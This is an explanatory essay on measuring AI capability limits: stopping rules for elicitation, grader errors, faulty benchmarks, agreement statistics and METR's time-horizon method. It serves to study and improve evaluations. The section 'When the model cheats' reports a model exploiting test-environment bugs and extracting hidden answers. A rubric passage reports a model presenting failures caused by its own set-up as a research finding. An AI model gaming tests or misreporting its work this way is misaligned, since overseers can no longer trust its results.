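Rašić's *Vibecode Benchmarks* collects versions of the same four games, including a small strategy game, built by different models. Claude Opus 5 built the strategy game in July in 40 minutes for $21, and Opus 5.5 built it in September in 47 minutes for $14, both in Claude Code at the same effort setting. Anyone can play the two versions side by side. But each model got only one attempt of under an hour, so the collection doesn't show what either would do if given 12 hours and told what was wrong with its first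 version.

### When to stop trying

A determined tester can always think of one more prompt, so elicitation needs a stopping rule that the tester writes down in advance. This one uses the checks above:

1. Set the largest effort that matters for the decision. For a company, that might be what a person would charge for the job. For someone testing dangerous abilities, it is what a well-funded attacker could spend.
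2. Read the failed attempts, repair every cause that lies outside the model, and rerun them.
3. Double the budget until two doublings in a row add almost nothing, or until it reaches the maximum from the first step.
4. Try one harness of a different design, and one request rewritten by somebody who wants the model to succeed. If either helps, keep it and go back to the third step.
5. Stop, and publish the effort along with the result.

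AISI is working on a similar idea, which it calls "minimum informative budgets". It checks whether increasing the budget still lets a model complete harder tasks.

The third step can go badly wrong on a single long task. On The Last Ones, a tester who started at 2.5 million tokens and doubled to 5 and then 10 million would see no completions and would stop, well short of the 30 million at which models began to finish. Measuring partial progress helps avoid this mistake. AISI divides the exercise into 32 steps, so a tester can see whether the model gets further with each doubling even if it never reaches the end. Human working time also helps a tester judge whether a budget is large enough. If an hour's work uses millions of tokens, a 20-hour job probably won't fit into 10 million.

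No number of failures can prove absolutely that a model cannot do a task, because a prompt that nobody has tried might work. But hardly any decision requires absolute proof, because further effort soon becomes expensive. In its security tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose that each doubling adds 3 points and that a model succeeds 40% of the time at $20 an attempt. Reaching 70% would take ten doublings, which would multiply the cost by 1,024, to more than $20,000 an attempt. For most purposes, a model that needs that much money cannot do the job at 70% reliability. A claim that a model cannot do a task also needs a date, because the same budget buys more tokens as prices fall.

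A claim that a model cannot do a task is thus a claim about a stated amount of effort, and it can be as definite as a claim of success. An invented result for the game might read: "In November 2026, we asked Claude Fable 5 to make version 3 of Battle Drones a lot more fun, with a budget of up to $300 per run. None of its ten runs produced a game that most players wanted to play again. Doubling the budget, changing the harness and rewriting the request did not help." If someone later got a fun game out of Fable 5 for $5,000, that would not contradict this result, but getting one for $200 with a better request would show that the tester gave up too early.

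## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

The invented result for Battle Drones depends on asking players whether they want to play again. If the testers had only checked that the game ran and its controls worked, Fable 5 might well have passed in July with the same file, since Willison complained that the game wasn't any fun.

Graders also make mistakes, and these move the boundary too. Suppose a grader accepts a share s of the correct attempts and a share f of the incorrect ones. If the model's true chance of success is p, the tester will on average record a success rate of

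r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

If the reliability threshold is 80%, a model that succeeds 85% of the time falls short when its grader wrongly rejects one in ten correct attempts and accepts no incorrect ones, because 0.9 × 85% is 76.5%. A weaker model that succeeds 75% of the time clears the threshold if its grader accepts every correct attempt and three in ten incorrect ones, because 75% + 0.3 × 25% is 82.5%. Running more attempts doesn't correct these errors. It gives a more precise estimate of how often the grader passes the model, which still differs from how often the model succeeds.

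### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Crashes and wrong results in the cases tested | Faults nobody wrote a test for, and correct solutions that look different from the expected one | Much work to write, almost nothing per attempt |
| Expert review | Faults nobody listed in advance, such as code that works but is hard to maintain | Errors that a quick reading doesn't reveal | Expert time for every attempt |
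| Rubric (a list of requirements) | Each listed requirement, so the tester can see where the work fell short | Requirements nobody listed, and parts that don't fit together | Time to write the list, then someone to apply it |
| Model judge | Right answers in an unexpected form | Plausible errors, especially ones the judge would make itself | Little per attempt, plus human checks |

Expert reviewers need either the correct solution or enough time to work it out. In the consultant experiment, graders who had not seen the correct solution found recommendations written with GPT-4 more persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. Review is also expensive. Reviewing five attempts at each of 100 tasks takes 250 hours at half an hour per review. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its first trial, that costs $37,500, and a second reviewer doubles it.

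Model judges are cheap and can be better than crude automatic scoring, as *Flaw or Artifact?* found with reworded questions. But a judge that reads code without running it can accept faulty code that looks right. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, one agent became much more confident after seeing a solution that then failed. Model judges can also favour longer answers, or whichever answer they read first. A tester can check for an order effect by swapping the answers and seeing whether the verdict changes.

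The cheapest workable method is often to have a model judge every attempt and experts check a random sample. Suppose the judge accepts 300 of 500 attempts. Experts then review 30 of the accepted attempts and 30 of the rejected ones. They agree with 24 of the acceptances (80%) and overturn 3 of the rejections (10%). The corrected success rate is 60% × 80% + 40% × 10%, or 52% instead of 60%. At half an hour per attempt, the experts spend 30 hours on the sample, compared with 250 hours to review all 500 attempts. With a sample this small, the estimate could still be off by ten points, so a tester who has to tell 52% from 57% will need to pay for more reviews.

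### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic tests depend on someone's judgment about what to check. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests come from the project's own repair of the bug, so they may require details of that repair that the bug report doesn't include.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark, partly for this reason. It had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because one of its models did not solve them consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59% of the audited tasks. In one task, the tests called a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so an engineer who fixed the bug but picked another name would fail.

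OpenAI examined the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the 59% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks are sound, the 82 or so faulty ones make up 16% of all the tasks. A model that repaired every bug correctly might score no more than 84%, and the leading models were already scoring about 80%. At that level, a model's remaining failures are weak evidence of what it can't do.

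OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems in training. Contamination is especially misleading when the tests are too strict. A model that has to guess the function's name will nearly always fail, so passing is better evidence that a model remembers the original repair than that it has the skill to write one.

A tester can check for contamination by running a similar task that is less likely to be in the model's training data. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch AI's use of this method with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly a decade old and well covered in training data. The game itself determines whether a run is won, so success is not in dispute. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the hardest setting, then 35% on the sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the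 two percentages can't be compared directly, but Astra was evidently not just reproducing training data about the original.

Faulty benchmarks are not rare. In the same issue, Epoch announced its latest benchmark reviews. It marked one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and did not have enough information to judge four others.

### Whether anyone would accept the work

Tests can also be too lenient. In METR's review of code written for SWE-bench Verified, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Suppose an agent's changes pass the tests on 70% of tasks, and maintainers would accept half of those. Its success rate is then 35% by the maintainers' standard, so with a threshold of 50%, the tasks count as within the agent's ability only if passing the tests is enough.

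The maintainers' standard was harsh in one respect, because the agents could not revise their work in response to criticism, as human contributors usually can. The review therefore measures how often an agent's first submission was good enough, not how often the agent would have succeeded after one round of comments. The first-submission rate matters most to someone who wants to merge code without much supervision.

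Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, launched a benchmark based on this standard in October 2026. The benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. That score can't be compared directly with the half in METR's review, which counts only changes that had already passed a set of tests and comes from older agents on other tasks.

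Outside programming, the nearest equivalent to merging a change is an employer accepting a piece of work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) held models to the standard Epoch AI applies to its own staff. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

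The graders' rubrics listed the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. If a model met all of them, Epoch could safely hand the task over to it. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work had it come from an employee. The same work therefore scores 65% with partial credit but zero if only full success counts.

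Some points on a rubric are much easier to earn than others, so a score of 65% does not mean that the models were 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A rubric might well give this report credit for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing clearly, even though its main finding was an artefact of the set-up.

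Averages over rubric points can also hide how quickly a model's chance of full success rises. If a task has 20 required points and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one, raising that chance from 90% to 99% raises the expected average score by only 9 percentage points, but raises the chance of meeting all 20 from about 12% to about 82%.

| Chance of meeting each point | Chance of meeting all 20 |
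|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising the rubric score from 95% to 99% more than doubles the amount of work that needs no correction. Real rubric points are not independent, so the figures are only a guide.

Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Because the 65% describes a set of tasks that excludes at least one success, it is not an estimate of how much of Epoch's work a model could do. Hong's November trial, which included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the same outcome.

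### When the model cheats

A model can also satisfy the grader without doing the task. METR (2026) saw this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness.

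METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate depended mostly on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

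The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. The 270-hour estimate is well beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for that treatment extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

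Suppose that in ten attempts at a programming task, a model succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the tester discards those runs. For a user who needs the work done, 30% is the right figure, because a program that passes its tests only by cheating is useless. But 30% may understate how often the model would succeed if it couldn't cheat, since it might have completed some of those four attempts honestly. That rate lies somewhere between 30% and 70%. It would be 50% only if the model were as likely to cheat when it can do the task as when it can't. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the rate would be below 50%.

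Cheating that the tester doesn't notice counts as success under every treatment, so even the figure of 11.3 hours could be too high. In its work on AI agents inside the leading companies, METR had already found that the agent cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks.

If a tester wants to know what the model could do without cheating, the best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun those attempts. The instructions should also state what is forbidden, since METR believes that their exact wording affects how often a model cheats. Some shortcuts are acceptable, such as reusing a suitable function from elsewhere in the project, but an agent that looks up the expected output and prints it hasn't solved the task. If the instructions don't distinguish between the two, the tester will have to decide afterwards, when it is tempting to choose the rule that gives the more interesting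 result.

METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on results from other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared. Based on this evidence, METR believed that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. That judgement is reasonable, but much vaguer than a time horizon.

### Work without a checkable answer

All the graders so far had something to check against, even if only an employer's list of requirements. For a new research direction or a philosophical argument, there may be no agreed answer, or none for years. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's time horizon, like most AI benchmarks, uses tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easily verified. Epoch AI looked for signs that progress had sped up and found them mainly in programming and mathematics. It warns that models may not have improved as fast at work whose correctness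 is harder to verify.

METR (2026) tested some work of this kind when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. It used a contest in training a small language model quickly, a test of conceptual reasoning, and an open-ended research task that ends in a written report. The contest result can be measured, but someone has to judge the report. METR ran only a few such tests and relied more on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

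In November, METR published a larger set of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It included two kinds of task that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Press accounts of the first task give different impressions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, makes the slightly different claim that none was good enough for METR to use. Yet both also quote METR's grade for Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". A year earlier,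 METR had rated models "clearly below the bar".

A reader would think that the models had failed outright from the first statement alone, but that they had barely succeeded from the grade alone. Both can be true if a design can reach the bar without being one METR would choose to run. But they lead to different conclusions about the boundary, because a yes-or-no question about usefulness shows no change in a year, while the graded scale shows a good deal. Neither article says how many designs there were, how far METR's researchers agreed with one another, or how far behind people the models were at scoring arguments. The results are therefore a reason to doubt that coding skill carries over fully to judgement, but they can't show how large the gap is. Faisal adds that METR had few tasks of this kind, and quotes METR's Matt Putz, who calls such work "much harder to study, and especially to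 quantify".

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models also do less well on real work that employees give them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. The investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the difference using published data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Faisal reports that Naam found models complete real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google, and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with 80% success. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. The gap could come from stricter grading, but also from the missing background and vague requests in real tasks, and nobody has separated these causes.

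### When experts disagree

A defender of the models might reply that people also disagree about this kind of work. Researchers can differ over whether the same evaluation is useful or a waste of time, so a particular panel may dislike a model's work because of the panel's taste rather than a limit in the model's ability.

The reply is partly convincing. The maintainers in METR's study also judged human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and they rejected some of them. A model's acceptance rate means little without this comparison. If reviewers accept 40% of a model's changes and 80% of experienced contributors' changes, the model is worse than the contributors, but not as bad as the 40% alone suggests. If they accept only 45% of the contributors' changes, the reviewers are strict and the model is nearly as good as the contributors.

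Experts who disagree on matters of taste can still agree on clear faults. They may argue about whether a chart is elegant but agree that an experiment was badly set up if 22% of its runs returned nothing. Disagreement can also expose a mistake in the grading. Suppose a lawyer lists eleven changed clauses in a lease, and the model lists twelve. A second lawyer points out that an amendment to a definition also changed the twelfth clause. The model was right, so the tester should correct the answer key and regrade every attempt.

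Testers usually report agreement as the share of attempts on which two graders reach the same verdict, which can be very flattering. Suppose two reviewers each accept 90 of 100 attempts. They both accept 82 and both reject 2, so they agree on 84. But two reviewers who each accepted 90 attempts at random would agree on about 82 of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

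κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.11, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 18 attempts that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only two. If the reviewers had each accepted 50 attempts and still agreed on 84, κ would be 0.68. A tester should therefore publish the raw agreement, κ and the four counts (both accept, both reject, and each of the two ways to disagree). It also helps to give the model's success rate under the stricter reviewer and under the more lenient one. If the model meets the threshold under both, the reviewers' disagreement doesn't affect the claim that it meets the threshold.

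Someone using a model as a judge needs to compare its agreement with human experts to the experts' agreement with each other, using the same measures. A judge that agrees with each expert as often as the experts agree with each other has done about as well as this test can show. It may still be biased. Random disagreements between experts roughly cancel out over many attempts, but a judge's consistent preference for long answers does not.

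Where there is no answer key, the experts can provide the human comparison. Say five philosophers each score 50 arguments from 0 to 10. The tester measures how far each philosopher's scores are from the average of the other four, then measures how far the model's scores are from the averages of those same groups of four. If the philosophers are typically 1.2 points away and the model 2 points, the model has fallen short of human performance by a measure anyone can check. The method's weakness is that it rewards agreement with the majority. A model that spotted a flaw all five philosophers had missed would lose marks, so the tester should read the arguments on which the model's scores differ most from theirs.

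### Checks before recording a result

1. **Have a person solve the task.** Give a competent person the same materials and put their solution through the grader. If the grader rejects good work, repair it before testing any model.
2. **Submit some bad work.** Try an empty answer and a plausible wrong one. A grader that accepts either will inflate every score.
3. **Blind the reviewers.** Put all the work into the same format, remove anything that identifies the model, mix in human work and shuffle the order. Have at least two people review some of the same attempts.
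4. **Read the transcripts.** Start with surprising failures, which may be the grader's fault, and surprising successes, which may be cheating. Then read a random sample of the rest.
5. **Separate partial from full success.** Decide in advance which requirements are essential. Report the share of attempts that met all of them, and give the average score on the rubric separately.
6. **Fix the rule for cheating in advance.** If the model cheats anyway, report how many runs were affected and what the result would be under the other treatments.

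## Estimating the boundary from repeated trials

Suppose the tester has made these checks and runs one ticket from the job-queue backlog ten times, and the model fails every time. The observed success rate is 0%, but the true rate, p, could be higher. If p were 26%, the model would still fail all ten runs about 5% of the time. Statisticians conventionally treat anything rarer than that as implausible, so the tester can say with 95% confidence only that p is no higher than about 26%.

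For n failures and no successes, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is 30 or more.

| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The same arithmetic applies when every attempt succeeds. After ten successes in ten attempts, the lower bound on p is 74%, which is too low to support a claim of 80% reliability. Supporting that claim takes 14 successes in a row, and a claim of 99% reliability takes 299.

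Mixed results should be reported with a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true success rate p. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value at least 95% of the time. Seven successes in ten attempts give an interval from 35% to 93%, and 70 in 100 give one from 60% to 79%. In the lease example, the model succeeded in four of five attempts with six amendments and in one of five with ten. The intervals are 28% to 99% and 1% to 72%, so the true success rate could be 50% for both leases. These five attempts at each lease can't show that the model's limit lies between six and ten amendments.

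### More runs or more tasks

Running the same ticket 299 times would give a precise estimate of the model's success rate on that ticket but almost no information about the rest of the backlog. Results vary between attempts at the same task and also between tasks, because some tasks are harder for the model than others. Repeating the same tasks reduces only the uncertainty caused by variation between attempts.

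Suppose the tester draws n tasks at random and runs each one k times. The variance of the average success rate is

B / n + W / (nk)

where B is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt. Raising k shrinks the W term and leaves B / n as it was.

In practice B is often the larger of the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how GPT-5 did on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed third all had a success rate of 50%, B would be about 0.17 and W about 0.08. The typical error in the average (the square root of the variance) would then be:

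| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 30 | 6 | 180 | 7.8 points |
| 30 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 7.5 points |
| 180 | 1 | 180 | 3.7 points |

Running 30 tasks six times each reduces the error in the estimated boundary only slightly compared with running them once, but using the same 180 runs on 180 different tasks cuts it by more than half.

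Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in METR's public data on 26 models and 228 tasks. If runs were independent and their results depended only on the model and the length of the task, all of a model's runs at a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%, so later runs at a task mostly repeat the results of earlier ones.

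Measuring all-k success still requires repeated runs, since a single run can't show whether a model would succeed five times in a row. A tester who cares only about these 30 tickets can ignore B, because they don't need to generalise to other tickets.

Similar tasks, like repeated runs of one task, provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated tasks, though the problem is milder. For example, 20 tickets about slightly different date formats are closer to one task than to 20. METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to only about 80 families, the largest of which has 20 members.

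### How METR measures a time horizon

An average success rate also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks, so it's hard to interpret by itself. METR instead arranges tasks by how long they take people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It introduced this 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's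 estimate instead.

METR then runs the model on every task, typically six or eight times, and scores each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check for cheating and for runs whose token budget was too small.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. METR chooses the values of h and b that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

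The formula is easier to follow in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by exp(−b), which is almost exactly one half when b = 0.7. So if h is 4 hours, the odds are 1 to 1 on a four-hour task, 2 to 1 on a two-hour task, and 4 to 1 on a one-hour task. Odds of 4 to 1 are a success rate of 80%, so this model's 80% time horizon is about one hour.

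For any success rate q, the horizon is h / 2^(ln(q / (1 − q)) / b). With the same h and b:

| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 2.5 minutes |

A "four-hour model" on this scale is thus a 13-minute model for somebody who can accept only one failure in 20. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, although it's often misread as how long a model can work. METR says that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

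### Why the 99% figure is not a measurement

The table's last row follows from the formula, but no realistic experiment could confirm it. Even for a single task, the tester would need 299 successes in a row, and a horizon requires many different tasks of about the same length. For this reason, METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It adds that such short tasks are hard to design and to time reliably. The result would also depend heavily on faulty tasks. If 2% of the short tasks had a broken grader that rejected every answer, no model could reach 99% at any length.

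Real models also don't follow the curve at the easy end, where it predicts almost certain success. They occasionally fail a task that should be trivial. (So do people. METR, in a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, mentions research that suggests a human failure rate of between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 on trivial tasks.)

Those rare failures on easy tasks can change the estimate of what a model can do on tasks lasting a working day. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although the results were now better, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The original failures had required a shallow curve, because a steep one would have made them nearly impossible, and a shallow curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures,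 the curve could be steeper.

### Running out of long tasks

METR had too few tasks that the best models failed. In January 2026, it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and called the result Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that would take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates. No task was longer than 30 hours.

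The extra tasks helped at first, lowering the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 21 hours to 12, while the estimate itself changed from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. To calculate these intervals, METR randomly draws task families from its collection, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve. It does this many times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

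About three weeks later, Opus 4.6 came close to exhausting the new collection. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally and says it is very hard to tell different levels of ability apart in this range.

If two models have the slope used earlier and horizons of 32 and 64 hours, the curve predicts success rates of 67% and 80% on 16-hour tasks. On ten such tasks, the model with the longer horizon would succeed about one more time on average, a difference that could easily be luck. The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided for the same reason. Its successes on long tasks rule out a short horizon, but METR had hardly any tasks hard enough to rule out a very long one.

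In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. This is saturation, but it is harder to see than on a benchmark that stops at 100%. METR's measure has no maximum score, so the fitted curve will keep producing longer estimates after the tasks can no longer support them.

Cotra still changed her mind because of the result. In January she had guessed that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and thought anything from 15 to 40 hours fairly likely. By February, Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, half of her guess. That estimate may be wrong by a factor of two, but it was hard to reconcile with her forecast of slow growth through the year, so revising the forecast seems sensible.

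### How much depends on the analysis

METR's March note works through other reasonable ways to analyse the same data. The effects on recent models were:

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a different kind of curve | Up to 35% shorter | Up to 100% longer |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, similar for most others | Mostly shorter |
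| Correct for noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% shorter (0 to 60%) | Perhaps 20% longer (0 to 50%) |
| Count every task over eight hours as eight hours | 10 to 15% shorter | Little change |

METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had made the 50% horizons of recent models up to 20% too long.

Most of the changes shorten the best models' 50% horizons, so the published figures were probably on the high side, but nearly all the alternative estimates stay inside the confidence intervals. According to the note, the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any choice of method. For example, removing the public tasks, which make up only about 15% of the collection, lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a few AI research tasks in which the model has to optimise something, and Opus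 4.6 is particularly good at those. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

The January update is further evidence. When METR changed the tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed.

The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task that an expert puts at 16 hours could therefore take only four. The lengths of the longest tasks are also likely to be overestimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its estimate was too high.

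*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points to an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only successful human attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed much longer and gave up. Accounting for failed attempts makes the horizons 28 to 47% longer in this analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

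### What a doubling means

Estimates of how fast the time horizon grows are more reliable than estimates of its length. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, all the horizons would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. That could happen if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

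A doubling of the horizon may still not always represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to estimate how difficulty varies with human completion time, instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rose, so a task that takes people 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for models than one that takes them three. Below and above that range, longer tasks were clearly harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

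This mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell in the flat range. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model from its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore track the growth of models' ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

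Gregory Lewis makes a broader criticism in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but no measure of AI ability has equal units, so a chart can't show whether one model improved more than another. The flat stretch is one example. Equal units matter less for locating a boundary, though. A tester who wants to know whether a model can handle four-hour tasks can measure its success rate at four hours without deciding how much better a four-hour model is than a two-hour one.

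### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's replacement for the outdated task collection. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as the more open-ended work described earlier. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

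The new doubling time of about 110 days means the time horizon grows about tenfold a year. METR's original chart had a doubling time of seven months, or a bit more than threefold growth a year. Whether growth appears to have sped up since then depends on where the trend line starts. In January, METR had already put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new estimate lies between these two, so it is better evidence that fast growth has continued than that it has accelerated.

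The longer tasks don't remove the older difficulties. If an expert's estimate can be wrong by a factor of four, a "40-hour" task could take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours. The month before, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that there is no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising with human time in the same way beyond the old range. METR said in the title of its update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

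### Whether the curve describes ordinary work

Evidence from real use came out within two days of the update. In September, OpenAI had announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks staff delegate to them that would take a person two to four hours.

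These statements are compatible because "can carry out" doesn't specify a success rate. An agent may finish some jobs that take days and still fail more than half of those that take an afternoon. But a manager who had read only the September announcement would probably have expected much more than 46%.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives 80% horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, based on OpenAI's data and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark estimates it compares them with are about nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

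Naam calculated the benchmark figures in this comparison by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, so they are not METR measurements. The ratios depend heavily on which estimate he uses. When he uses a reconstruction for the leading models on 1 September, which gives 26.7 hours, the ratios become 133 and 177. Still, no plausible correction to the conversion would reduce nine hours to 16 minutes.

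Some of the gap comes from the 80% threshold. If the 46% and the 16 minutes describe the same agents, a curve of METR's type through both points reaches 50% success at a task length of a little over two hours. That is still far less than a working week, but the agents are more useful than the 16-minute figure suggests.

The 80% horizon is also extremely sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, which Naam lists among the objections to his argument. The model in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. If 15% of the tasks its users gave it were impossible, perhaps because a file was missing or the idea being tested was wrong, it would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall to 15 minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall only to 2.8 hours. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, it could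 not reach 80% at any task length. METR's tasks are self-contained, so far fewer of them should be impossible.

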